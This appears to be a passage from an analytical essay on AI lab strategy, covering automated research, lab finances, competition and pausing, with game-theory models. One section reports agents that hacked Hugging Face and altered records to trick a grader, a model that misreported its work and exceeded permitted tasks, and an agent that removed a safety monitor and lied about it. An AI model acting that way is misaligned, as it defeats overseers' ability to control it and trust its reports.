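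METR gave several reasons why its estimate could be too high. Progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. The gains may also be limited to tasks that software or a language model can grade, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A lab could get twice as good at those tasks each year without getting better at deciding which problems are worth working on.

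There is a little direct evidence about that kind of judgement. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and better models have come out since. Still, the result fits OpenAI's account that its staff choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue. McCandlish likewise says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

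### When a speed-up feeds itself

Doubling the pace of research is useful to a lab, but proponents of the continuity view usually go further and predict a loop in which better models speed up research and faster research produces better models. Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to develop and makes researchers 1.3 times as fast. If the next generation needs 1.2 times as much work, it will take 12 × 1.2 / 1.3, or about 11.1 months, and the one after that 10.2. The loop is then self-sustaining. If each generation needs 1.4 times as much work as the last, the next takes 12.9 months and the one after takes 13.9. AI helps researchers equally in both cases, but in the second it can't keep up with the growing difficulty. (The numbers are invented, and a growing supply of chips would shorten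 all these times.)

Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI development were strengthening but not yet self-sustaining. METR's finding is consistent with this, since a lab can work at twice its old speed whether or not the loops are self-sustaining. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. This favours the continuity view, but METR had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident in its assessment. Outsiders can't judge the assessment because Anthropic removed the supporting analysis from the public version.

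Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully automates its own development less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes that rising difficulty won't slow progress. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had considered whether progress might level off or run into shortages of energy and chips, but thought this unlikely because it saw no flattening. However, Anthropic had already found that human code review was a new bottleneck.

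### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models can't lead to human-level intelligence however much labs improve them. In a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he based part of his argument on how much data children take in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the eyes send the brain about 20 megabytes a second. That comes to about 10^15 bytes, or some 50 times the text used to train a large language model at the time. He concluded that people learn most of what they know about the world by seeing it and acting in it, and that text leaves much of this out.

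The factor of 50 makes the comparison look stronger than it is. Much of what the eyes send is repetitive, as when a child looks at the same wall for an hour. People blind from birth also reason well. LeCun replied to the point about repetition that a learning system needs redundancy, because it can predict only what has some regular structure.

Another part of his case is mathematical. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has an independent probability e of taking the answer off course for good, the probability that an answer of n tokens stays on course is

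(1 − e)^n

With e at 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays on course 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never does.

This part of the argument has become much less convincing because it treats every error as permanent, and reasoning models often notice and correct their mistakes. A model that repaired 95% of its errors would stay on course for 1,000 tokens about 95% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon of at least 16 hours would be nearly impossible if errors only accumulated. Models are still less reliable on long tasks than on short ones, but their reliability falls much more slowly than the simple formula predicts.

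LeCun's alternative is a world model, a system that learns to predict what will happen next and plans by comparing the likely results of different actions. His version predicts a simplified description of a video rather than every pixel, leaving out unpredictable details such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

He may be right that an AI needs something like this to match people at physical tasks. But AI research consists mostly of reading, writing code and running experiments on computers, so a model with a poor grasp of the physical world might still do much of it. The labs' strategy could still work if language models don't reach human-level intelligence by themselves, as long as they become good enough at research to help find whatever comes next, including a world model if that is what's missing.

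### Continual learning as a test case

Continual learning is a better test of the missing-idea view, because an automated researcher would probably benefit from it. Yao, Tang and Liang all regard it as unsolved, and Liang expects it to be the next step. At the January 2026 summit, Tang distinguished "scaling the known", by adding data to current methods, from "scaling the unknown", by looking for undiscovered paradigms (ChinaTalk's translation).

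A language model learns during training, when software adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. The model can use information in the text a user gives it, but it loses that information once the text is gone. One remedy is to keep adjusting the weights as new experience arrives, but the adjustments that teach a new task also tend to damage what the network learned before. Researchers have called this problem catastrophic forgetting since the 1980s.

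Researchers have made some progress without solving this. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a group at MIT had a model write its own study notes on a passage, then trained it on the notes. The model then answered 47.0% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% for a model trained on the passage itself. But as it learned more passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones.

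Labs can also work around the problem by having an agent keep a file of notes to read before each task, or by giving the model room for much longer text. If such methods keep improving, continual learning may arrive gradually, as Yao expects, without a separate breakthrough. But notes don't replace every kind of learning. Someone can read a full account of how a colleague debugs a system and still be slow at it, because the skill comes from practice. The models in Epoch AI's board-game test, described at the start, showed little sign of learning from practice.

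Frequent retraining is another substitute for continual learning, at least inside a lab. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. A lab that trains a new model every month or two can include much of what its researchers have recently learned in the next one. Its automated researcher then learns in steps, even though no single model learns after training. This would be much less useful to a hospital or law firm whose private experience never enters the training data. Continual learning could therefore be essential for a good digital employee but only helpful for automating AI research.

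That possibility makes the continuity view more plausible as a strategy for a large lab than as a theory of intelligence. The strategy requires retraining every few weeks, which takes far more chips than a model that learned as it went would need. Liang, whose biggest constraint is computing power, therefore has more reason than Anthropic to look for a new method.

### How OpenAI got its reasoning models

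Reasoning models are the most recent paradigm that a leading lab introduced, and OpenAI developed them while racing to release products. Both sides of the debate over long-term research and leaderboard competition can find support in this history.

The published work starts with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), in which an OpenAI team trained a second model to judge whether solutions to school math problems were correct. The main model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the second picked the one it rated highest. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered only once. So a year before ChatGPT, the researchers had evidence that using more computation to answer a question could make up for a model being much smaller.

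Hunter Lightman joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on competition mathematics while his colleagues launched ChatGPT, according to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* (2025), based on interviews with the researchers. In May 2023, two months after GPT-4 came out, he and others published *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained a model to judge each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, and used it to choose among many attempts at each problem. The system solved 78% of a sample of difficult competition problems.

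The breakthrough came later that year, when researchers combined a language model with reinforcement learning and gave it more time to work through a problem. TechCrunch reports that the project needed people and chips that OpenAI could have used elsewhere. Lightman said that research at the company was bottom-up, and that the company backed the project once his team showed evidence. The project's leaders included Sutskever, Chen and Pachocki, so it had strong support at the top. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

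The researchers who tell this story had reason to make their employer look open to new ideas, and nobody has published an account from the teams that lost chips to the project. But the papers confirm that the work began years before it led to a product.

Defenders of steady improvement can point out that o1 was built on a pretrained language model. A model too weak to succeed occasionally would have learned little from reinforcement learning. Years of scaling, funded partly because labs were competing, had made the base model good enough. The o1 team also measured its progress on benchmarks, so in this case improving benchmark scores and searching for a new paradigm overlapped.

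But o1 took more than scaling. A small group had to spend years on mathematics, which few ChatGPT users had asked for, and managers had to allow it. A lab that had put everyone on the next chatbot might have had an excellent base model without knowing how to turn it into a model like o1.

Answers in mathematics are also either right or wrong, which is rare among open problems, so the team could show executives a rising score long before it had anything to sell. Jerry Tworek, who had led the reasoning team, could not get the resources he wanted for continual learning, where it is much harder to show that a model has learned from a month of work without forgetting anything important. A lab that wants to give the next paradigm the same chance may first have to build a test that shows early progress.

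## Can a lab afford to stay out of the race?

A lab that spends years on continual learning has to pay for chips and salaries even if no ranking reflects its work. Defenders of competition think it will run out of money or people before it finishes. In the two-lab game, they expect a patient lab to get a low payoff while its rival races. Whether they are right depends partly on what labs have gained by reaching first place and partly on what has happened to labs that didn't try to.

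### What first place earns

Public figures show no clear pattern of revenue rising at labs that take the lead in the rankings and suffering at labs that lose it. We would expect that pattern if customers followed the rankings closely.

| Period | First place on Epoch AI's index | What happened to the business |
|---|---|---|
| April to November 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic's revenue tripled between the first and second halves of the year |
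| From November 2025 | Google, with Gemini 3 Pro | OpenAI declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, which has since grown to about 1.2 billion weekly users |
| June and July 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI, by a point or less | Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145% to 45% in the third quarter |

Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. It took in $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 and $3.43 billion in the second. OpenAI had the top model for most of that year, and its revenue also grew quickly, so both labs did well even though only one could be first.

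Three episodes can't establish much, and their timing doesn't show what caused what. Companies take months to test a model and sign a contract, so revenue may follow rank with a delay. Anthropic may also have led in coding, which matters more to its customers than a general index does. The slowdown in 2026 is also easy to misread, because growth of 45% would still have brought in about $17 billion in the third quarter, slightly more than the whole first half of the year.

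Investors seem to have reacted more to Anthropic's finances than to its leaderboard rank. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that their estimates of the company's value fell recently after it disclosed some financial details at an investor event.

One figure in the prospectus helps separate rank from other reasons for growth. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026. This measure takes the customers a company had a year ago and divides what they spend now by what they spent then, counting those who left as zero. The customers Anthropic had a year earlier were therefore spending about nine times as much in total.

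Total revenue grew about 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If the same retention rate applied then, existing customers accounted for about 9/14, or nearly two-thirds, of the later revenue. This estimate is rough because the retention and growth figures cover different periods. On this estimate, most of the growth came from existing customers who found more uses for Claude, rather than from new customers choosing the top-ranked model.

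Better models still mattered. A customer may spend more because a new Claude can handle longer jobs. But the customer benefits because the model is better than its predecessor, even if a rival's model scores a point higher. A lab could therefore be right to keep improving its product but wrong to care much about being first.

A good study of switching would follow the same customers before and after a rival's release, and compare those free to leave with those under contract. It would also record whether the new model was better at each customer's own work. Without such evidence, nobody can say how far a lab could fall in the rankings before its customers left. The figures cover labs at or near the top, so they are little help in judging a lab two years behind.

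### What competing costs

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 overstates the cost of competing. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, but The Indian Express explains that $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued financial instruments that convert into shares, and they became more valuable as the company did. The loss from running the business was $693 million.

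Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. By that measure, it has used up only about $10 billion of its investors' money, and revenue has covered most of its other costs. This is the best evidence that competing pays for research, because a lab with no customers that spent as much would have needed far more from investors.

But some of the cost is still to come. The New York Times has counted agreements worth up to $807 billion for computing power, chips and data centres over the next decade, though some are conditional and the final bill could be lower. A lab without such commitments can survive a bad year on much less revenue.

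### Habit as protection

Jenny Xiao, who invests in AI start-ups, thinks OpenAI's advantage now lies in its users' habits. Her investments give her a reason to believe that companies can succeed without the best model, but ChatGPT's growth supports her view, because it continued while different labs took first place.

OpenAI's own managers seem less sure that habit is enough to keep users, judging by Altman's "code red" when Gemini 3 came out. ChatGPT may have kept its users partly because OpenAI responded so quickly. If so, its growth doesn't show what would have happened if the company had ignored Google.

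DeepSeek is a better test because it actually neglected its users. According to ChinaTalk, Liang told investors that DeepSeek had put so little effort into its consumer products that it considered closing them last year, but kept them because the users were so loyal. Most of these users bring in little money, though, and companies that pay for a model by the task may be less loyal than people using a cheap or free chatbot.

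Habit helps only labs that already have users. ChatGPT got its users by being early, and a start-up that spends five years on research will have to persuade people to give up a product they use every day. So if Xiao is right, long-term research is safer for OpenAI than for most of the labs that have chosen it.

### DeepSeek's record

DeepSeek relied on money from Liang's hedge fund until 2026. Its V3 and R1 models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, and Chinese businesses and government bodies rushed to connect R1 to their systems. Much of this was a fad, in ChinaTalk's view, but some of the companies stayed as paying customers.

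DeepSeek did little to turn the attention into revenue. At the May 2026 meeting, Liang gave investors a hypothetical revenue figure of hundreds of millions of dollars from business customers for the year. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, a rate at which it would earn that much in less than two weeks.

The next major model, V4, came out in April 2026, about 15 months after R1. First place on Epoch AI's index would change hands nine times in that period at its usual rate. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* describes V4 as the largest model with downloadable weights at the time. It runs on Huawei's chips, and after a permanent price cut, output text from the Pro version cost about a thirty-fifth as much as output from OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

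DeepSeek's slow pace may not be a choice. US export rules stop it from freely buying the best American chips, and Reuters reports that Liang sees access to resources, not technical knowledge, as the main gap with the United States. A lab with fewer chips would release less often even if it wanted to race. DeepSeek's record therefore shows how a patient lab can fare under a chip shortage, and a patient American lab might do better.

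V4 hasn't put DeepSeek in the lead. On Arena's November 2026 leaderboard, V4-Flash was 91 points behind first place, so it should win about 37 of 100 votes against the top model. Flash is not DeepSeek's strongest version, so this result somewhat understates the lab's position. DeepSeek also has strong competition among open models. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, counts Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro among the best of them, with 46 points on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 54 to 58 for the leading closed models.

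DeepSeek's influence has been greater than its rank. With R1, it gave other labs a method for building a reasoning model and a model they could study. It also published multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. A lab that publishes its methods can change the field and still be overtaken. If its aim is progress in AI, it has succeeded anyway, but being overtaken is a problem if it needs the revenue.

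### The end of DeepSeek's no-fundraising rule

In June 2026, DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round, at a valuation above $50 billion. In April, according to The Decoder, the figures under discussion had been at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion. DeepSeek released V4 that month, but the release may not be the reason for the increase.

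A Chinese article that Sinocism (2026) translates gives the main contributions:

| Investor | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 |
| Tencent | 10 |
| CATL, a battery maker | 5 |
| NetEase | 3 |
| JD.com | 3 |
| IDG Capital | 3 |
| China's national AI investment fund | 1 |

These add up to 45 billion, so other investors must have supplied the rest. The article describes the round as breaking Liang's principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization."

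The terms strongly favoured Liang. According to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, investors put their money into a partnership that he manages, not into DeepSeek itself. They have no votes and can't sell for five years, except for the state fund, which invested directly, can vote and is free to sell. The Information first reported these terms, and Reuters could not immediately confirm them.

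Liang also gave up little of the company. DeepSeek was worth about 367.5 billion yuan before the investment and about 417.5 billion after it. Investors in the round got 12% of the company, but Liang supplied two-fifths of the money himself, so the others together got only about 7%.

If the reported terms are accurate, the deal removes the danger in the two-period example based on Manso's work, where a failed idea ended the lab's funding. An investor who is disappointed in 2028 can neither withdraw the money nor vote to make DeepSeek work on something else. Few founders could get such terms, though. Liang already had a famous lab and could put in nearly $3 billion of his own money.

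It is unclear whether the funding round means that Liang's patient strategy failed. DeepSeek did need more money than a hedge fund was providing, as defenders of competition would have predicted. But it raised the money without ranking first, and investors accepted the terms after hearing that research would come before profit. According to ChinaTalk, Liang reportedly paused a further round and postponed plans to list shares after the transcript leaked, which a company desperate for cash probably would not have done.

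DeepSeek's $7.4 billion funding round won't be enough for it to match its American rivals. Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* compares the round with the $65 billion Anthropic raised in May and the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March. DeepSeek can afford to stay out of the race for rank, but so far it has also had to accept being behind.

### Two years without a release

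Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company Sutskever founded in June 2024, has gone much further than DeepSeek. Its founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024). By 14 November 2026, SSI had released no model, product or paper and given no public demonstration, according to FutureSearch (2026).

This hasn't stopped it from raising money. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* lists three rounds:

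- $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion
- $2 billion in April 2025, at $32 billion
- $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026, at an undisclosed valuation

The last figure is less certain than the others. NVIDIA (2026) announced a "substantial investment" without naming a sum, and SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, puts the deal at several billion dollars.

Nvidia invested in SSI after getting what it called "rare access" to the company's research. A patient funder should check the research this way, and Nvidia's decision to invest is some evidence that SSI has more to offer than a famous founder. But Nvidia also sells the chips that SSI will use, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) predicts that the investment will come back to Nvidia through those purchases. Nvidia can therefore benefit from the deal even if the research produces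 nothing useful.

The deal will increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up", which fits Liang's description of exploration as cheap until an idea shows promise. After that, a patient lab needs chips as much as any other lab does. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the roughly $8 billion SSI has raised in total would last about eight months.

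SSI has about 50 employees, so it spends little on salaries for a frontier lab. Daniel Gross, the only one of its three founders to leave, went to Meta in June 2025, around the time Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI. FutureSearch could find only two people at SSI publicly known to have been senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

Globes also reported in August that investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. The article deserves some caution, since it repeated one investor's claim that SSI would launch a model within days, and no launch followed. If the pressure is real, even a lab with $8 billion and no products can't count on its funders to wait indefinitely.

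No outsider can tell whether SSI's research is going well, because one would expect its silence whether the lab was close to something important or stuck.

### Start-ups that raise money before they have a rank

FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* compares SSI with other new companies founded by famous researchers. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs is working on world models instead of language models. It was less than three months old when it raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). It had released no public model by October.

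Ineffable Intelligence has a similar record. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, founded it in late 2025 to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of from human data. The company has raised $1.1 billion, partly from a British government fund, and had published no models or papers by October.

Investors valued Reflection AI, which makes models that anyone can download, at $25 billion in March, seven months before it released its first model. Its staff grew from about 60 to 230 in roughly a year, with nearly all of that growth before the release. So a lab can recruit and raise billions without a leaderboard rank, at least while investors are enthusiastic about AI.

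A low rank may hurt a lab more than having no rank. Reflection's first model, Beam 1.0, came out on 16 October and scored 30 on Artificial Analysis's index, when fifth place required 54. Inkling, a model from former OpenAI executive Mira Murati's lab, Thinking Machines, started in thirteenth place out of about a hundred with a score of 41. By October it scored 25, though much of the fall came from a change in the index. Before these releases, investors could imagine that either lab was close to the frontier.

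Thinking Machines also sells tools and Reflection is trying to build competitive models, so neither is purely a research lab, but both show how hard it is to enter the race late. Reflection pays SpaceX $150 million a month to rent computing power, under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. The $4.6 billion it has raised would cover about two and a half years of that rent if it had no other expenses.

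FutureSearch's median forecasts for when these companies will have a frontier model range from April 2031 for SSI to June 2039 for AMI Labs. FutureSearch concludes that their investors must be betting against self-improving AI. If OpenAI and Anthropic can soon automate research, they will be far ahead by the 2030s, and a new lab can succeed only if progress from today's approach levels off first.

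The forecasts are extremely uncertain, and the interval for AMI Labs runs from September 2030 to never. A lab counts as "frontier" if it ranks in the top five on a recognised index or experts judge it to be at an equivalent level. LeCun would object that a text index can't show whether a world model works. But FutureSearch is right that the investment makes most sense if there is still time for a new approach to matter.

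Investors probably don't have to believe that AMI Labs is likely to succeed. It was worth about $4.5 billion after its funding round, and investors recently valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. If success made AMI worth as much as Anthropic and failure made it worthless, a 0.3% chance of success would be enough to justify the price. If investors also wanted a 15% annual return over ten years and expected later rounds to halve their share, the required chance would still be only about 2.4%.

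A famous scientist starting a long-term research lab can fairly easily find investors who are willing to wait for returns. Their funding is weak evidence that the research will succeed, since they can expect nearly all such labs to fail and still be glad to fund them.

Investors could stop providing this money. The report on Anthropic's filing describes a global sell-off in technology shares and growing unease about spending on AI. A lab with no revenue depends on investor confidence each time it needs another round, while Anthropic can pay most of its running costs from sales.

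### Patience inside a large company

Tencent can fund research whether or not its latest model ranks well, because it earns money from games, advertising and WeChat. When people complained that it was slow on AI, Yao could reply that it was taking a long-term approach. Investors might have refused to fund a start-up that drew the same complaint.

Tencent also offset some of the risk of moving slowly by investing 10 billion yuan in DeepSeek for a stake of about 2.4%. The stake carries no vote, but Tencent will gain if DeepSeek, a more adventurous lab, finds the next paradigm. Tencent still can't wait indefinitely, because an AI assistant that replaced some of what people do on WeChat would threaten the income that funds the rest of the company.

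A researcher who joins a rich company gives up some control. ChinaTalk describes how Larry Page, then head of Google, persuaded Demis Hassabis to sell DeepMind. Hassabis could spend his best years raising money for research or use Google's money and start at once. He chose Google, and the lab later shared in a Nobel Prize. But the lab became more entangled in Google's business than he had expected, and he lost the final say over what it produced. He resigned in August 2026 to work on drug discovery and the effects of AI on society.

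His case suggests that a wealthy parent company can support long-term research for years and then redirect it once the technology matters to the rest of its business. It doesn't show that selling was a mistake, since DeepMind might have achieved much less on its own.

Money can also help a lab recover from the opposite mistake, chasing a high rank. Llama 4's second place on Arena hurt Meta's credibility instead of bringing in developers, but Meta's advertising revenue meant it could afford to reorganise its AI division and try again. The episode isn't good evidence that a high rank is worthless, because Meta hadn't released the model that earned it. A lab that took second place with a model it had released might have done much better.

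### The cases side by side

OpenAI and Anthropic are included for comparison. OpenAI lists five product announcements between 22 September and 4 November 2026, more than most of the patient labs have made since they began.

| Lab | Source of money | Release pace | Results so far | Standing in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder's hedge fund, then a $7.4 billion round | 15 months from R1 to V4 | Influential open models, modest revenue | Useful and cheap, but behind the leaders |
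| SSI | About $8 billion from investors | Nothing in 29 months | Unknown outside the company | Unranked |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion from investors | No public model | Too early to judge | Unranked |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion from investors, including a state fund | No public model | Too early to judge | Unranked |
| Thinking Machines | More than $2 billion from investors, some sales | Inkling and a smaller version | A tool business and mid-ranked models | 25 and 26 on Artificial Analysis's index |
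| Reflection AI | About $4.6 billion from investors | First model in October 2026 | Fast hiring, one open model | 30 on the same index |
| Tencent | Games, advertising and WeChat | Hy3 preview in 2026 | Feedback from users, a stake in DeepSeek | Under criticism for being slow |
| Meta | Advertising | Llama 4 in 2025, Muse models in 2026 | Lost credibility over Llama 4, then recovered | Fourth of five labs on the Vals index |
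| OpenAI | Customers and investors | Several announcements a month | Revenue running at more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2025 | Third of five on the Vals index |
| Anthropic | Customers and investors | New Claude models throughout 2026 | $16.3 billion in revenue in half a year | Second of five on the Vals index |

None of the research-first labs in the table has reached first place, but most have had only a year or two. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funded some research programmes for longer than SSI has existed before deciding whether to renew them. OpenAI's work on reasoning took about three years to get from the 2021 paper on math problems to o1, and it started with a strong language model and a large company's computers.

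The table is also a poor sample of patient labs, because every lab in it has a founder who was already famous or a parent company that was already rich. An unknown team that spent three years on an idea and ran out of money would probably have closed without any press coverage.

Selective press coverage can make patience look much safer than it is. Suppose one patient lab in ten succeeds, and journalists write about 90% of the successes but only 10% of the failures. Out of 100 patient labs, they would write about nine successes and nine failures. A reader who knew only the articles would conclude that patience works half the time.

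Labs that raced and failed are missing too, for the same reason. Most people would struggle to name half of the dozen large models that reached the Chinese market before Zhipu's in 2023. A fair comparison would start with all the labs that raised money in a given year, record the strategy each announced, and check five years later how many still existed and what they had discovered.

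## Does competition force early releases, and can labs slow down together?

Labs that race often say they have no choice. Competition forces a lab to release a model only if holding it back would seriously harm the lab. Evidence that a rival's success brought a release forward doesn't show that the release was forced, because the lab may have given in to pressure it could have resisted.

### Releases under pressure

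Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a "code red" memo about two weeks later. According to press reports, he told them to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and to put off work on advertising, on shopping and health agents, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. The Wall Street Journal reported that he also wanted "better use of user signals", the kind of evidence that had misled OpenAI in the GPT-4o incident that spring. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

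The Journal also reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the extra resources had helped but weren't the reason the model came out that week. Both accounts could be true. Nobody trains a frontier model in ten days, so most of the work must have come before the memo. Google's success probably moved the date by weeks rather than months. The projects Altman postponed were mostly products, so the memo is poor evidence that competition took resources away from long-term research.

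Reports about safety testing are more worrying. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from months. Its sources blamed competitive pressure. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

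With automation, labs can test as much in fewer days. But automated tests check for problems that someone has already thought of, and they would probably miss the kind that took GPT-4's testers two months to find.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies also take competitors into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

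Anthropic's condition is hard to meet because models that reach the top of Epoch AI's index have stayed there for a median of about seven weeks, so a lab will rarely have a significant lead. If every lab adopted such a clause, the least careful one could end up setting the standard for the rest. The labs argue that stopping alone does little good if a less careful rival carries on. That is reasonable, but it assumes that a pause has no effect on what the rival does.

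### What happened when OpenAI waited

In July 2026, OpenAI tested an unreleased research model on cybersecurity tasks. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes how agents running the model communicated through a shared software repository and together hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to look for answers. They then altered the records of their actions to trick the automatic grader. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios.

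The pause included two weeks without reinforcement learning on models meant for release. The Bulgarian newspaper Standart reports that OpenAI said it would slow down again if it couldn't guarantee enough control and safety. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, after this delay. Later that month, OpenAI said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks involving external tools.

On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an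 awkward time to have no new flagship model. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on some coding benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed it on the Artificial Analysis index at a lower price per token. OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving its predecessor.

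| Model | Artificial Analysis index, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 57 |

By the time the new model arrived, OpenAI's best model on sale was about eight points behind Anthropic's, and the release moved OpenAI back up to second. The average cost of a task on the index also fell, from $6.24 with GPT-6 Astra to $4.00. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. That comparison leaves out nine tasks on which a fallback model had replaced Fable. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent but had become less useful in many ways, and that he still mostly used Claude Opus 5.5.

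This is good evidence that competition did not force OpenAI to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company tolerated a somewhat lower rank for a few weeks, less than a year after the code red. It is harder to tell whether the wait cost OpenAI revenue, because it is still a private company and doesn't publish quarterly accounts.

But a seven-week delay at a company with about 1.2 billion weekly users is weak evidence of what would happen to a smaller lab, or to any lab that waited a year. OpenAI also had other models to sell during the delay. It may have had commercial reasons to hold this one back too, since an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. It would be harder to hold back a model that was dangerous only in the hands of terrorists and excellent for everyone else.

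Shelving one model also did not mean that customers had a safe one. In October, OpenAI said an agent running GPT-6 Astra, the model it had kept on sale, had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

Anthropic had already been through an involuntary pause. Parekh (2026) says in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the US government took the company's best models off the market for twenty days in June. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply the next quarter, perhaps partly because of the interruption. Even so, investors valued the company at $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November.

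### When waiting together pays

In the two-lab game described earlier, each lab gets 6 if both are patient and 4 if both race, while a lab that races alone gets 8. An agreement to be patient would help both labs, but each would gain by secretly breaking it, an incentive that inspection can remove.

Suppose inspectors catch a cheating lab with probability d, early enough for the other lab to start racing too. The cheat then gets 4 if they catch it and 8 if they don't, so cheating is worth

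4d + 8(1 − d) = 8 − 4d

Keeping the agreement is worth 6, so a lab gains by cheating only if d is below one-half. Inspectors can miss some cheating, but they need to catch it before the lab has an unbeatable lead. They also need to see inside the lab, because a company could train a much stronger model and use it for its own research without releasing anything that outsiders would notice.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models a race between labs without an agreement. The first lab to build a very powerful AI wins everything. Each lab has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a lab down, so the lab with the highest x − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The model also includes "enmity", e. At e = 0, a lab is as happy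 with a rival's safe AI as with its own, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second lab by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second lab can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second lab will therefore cut its precautions if s is greater than Δ/e, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without losing is

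s = Δ/e

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams (or 1, if Δ/e is larger than 1). With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity raises the safety level to 0.6 and cuts the probability to 40%.

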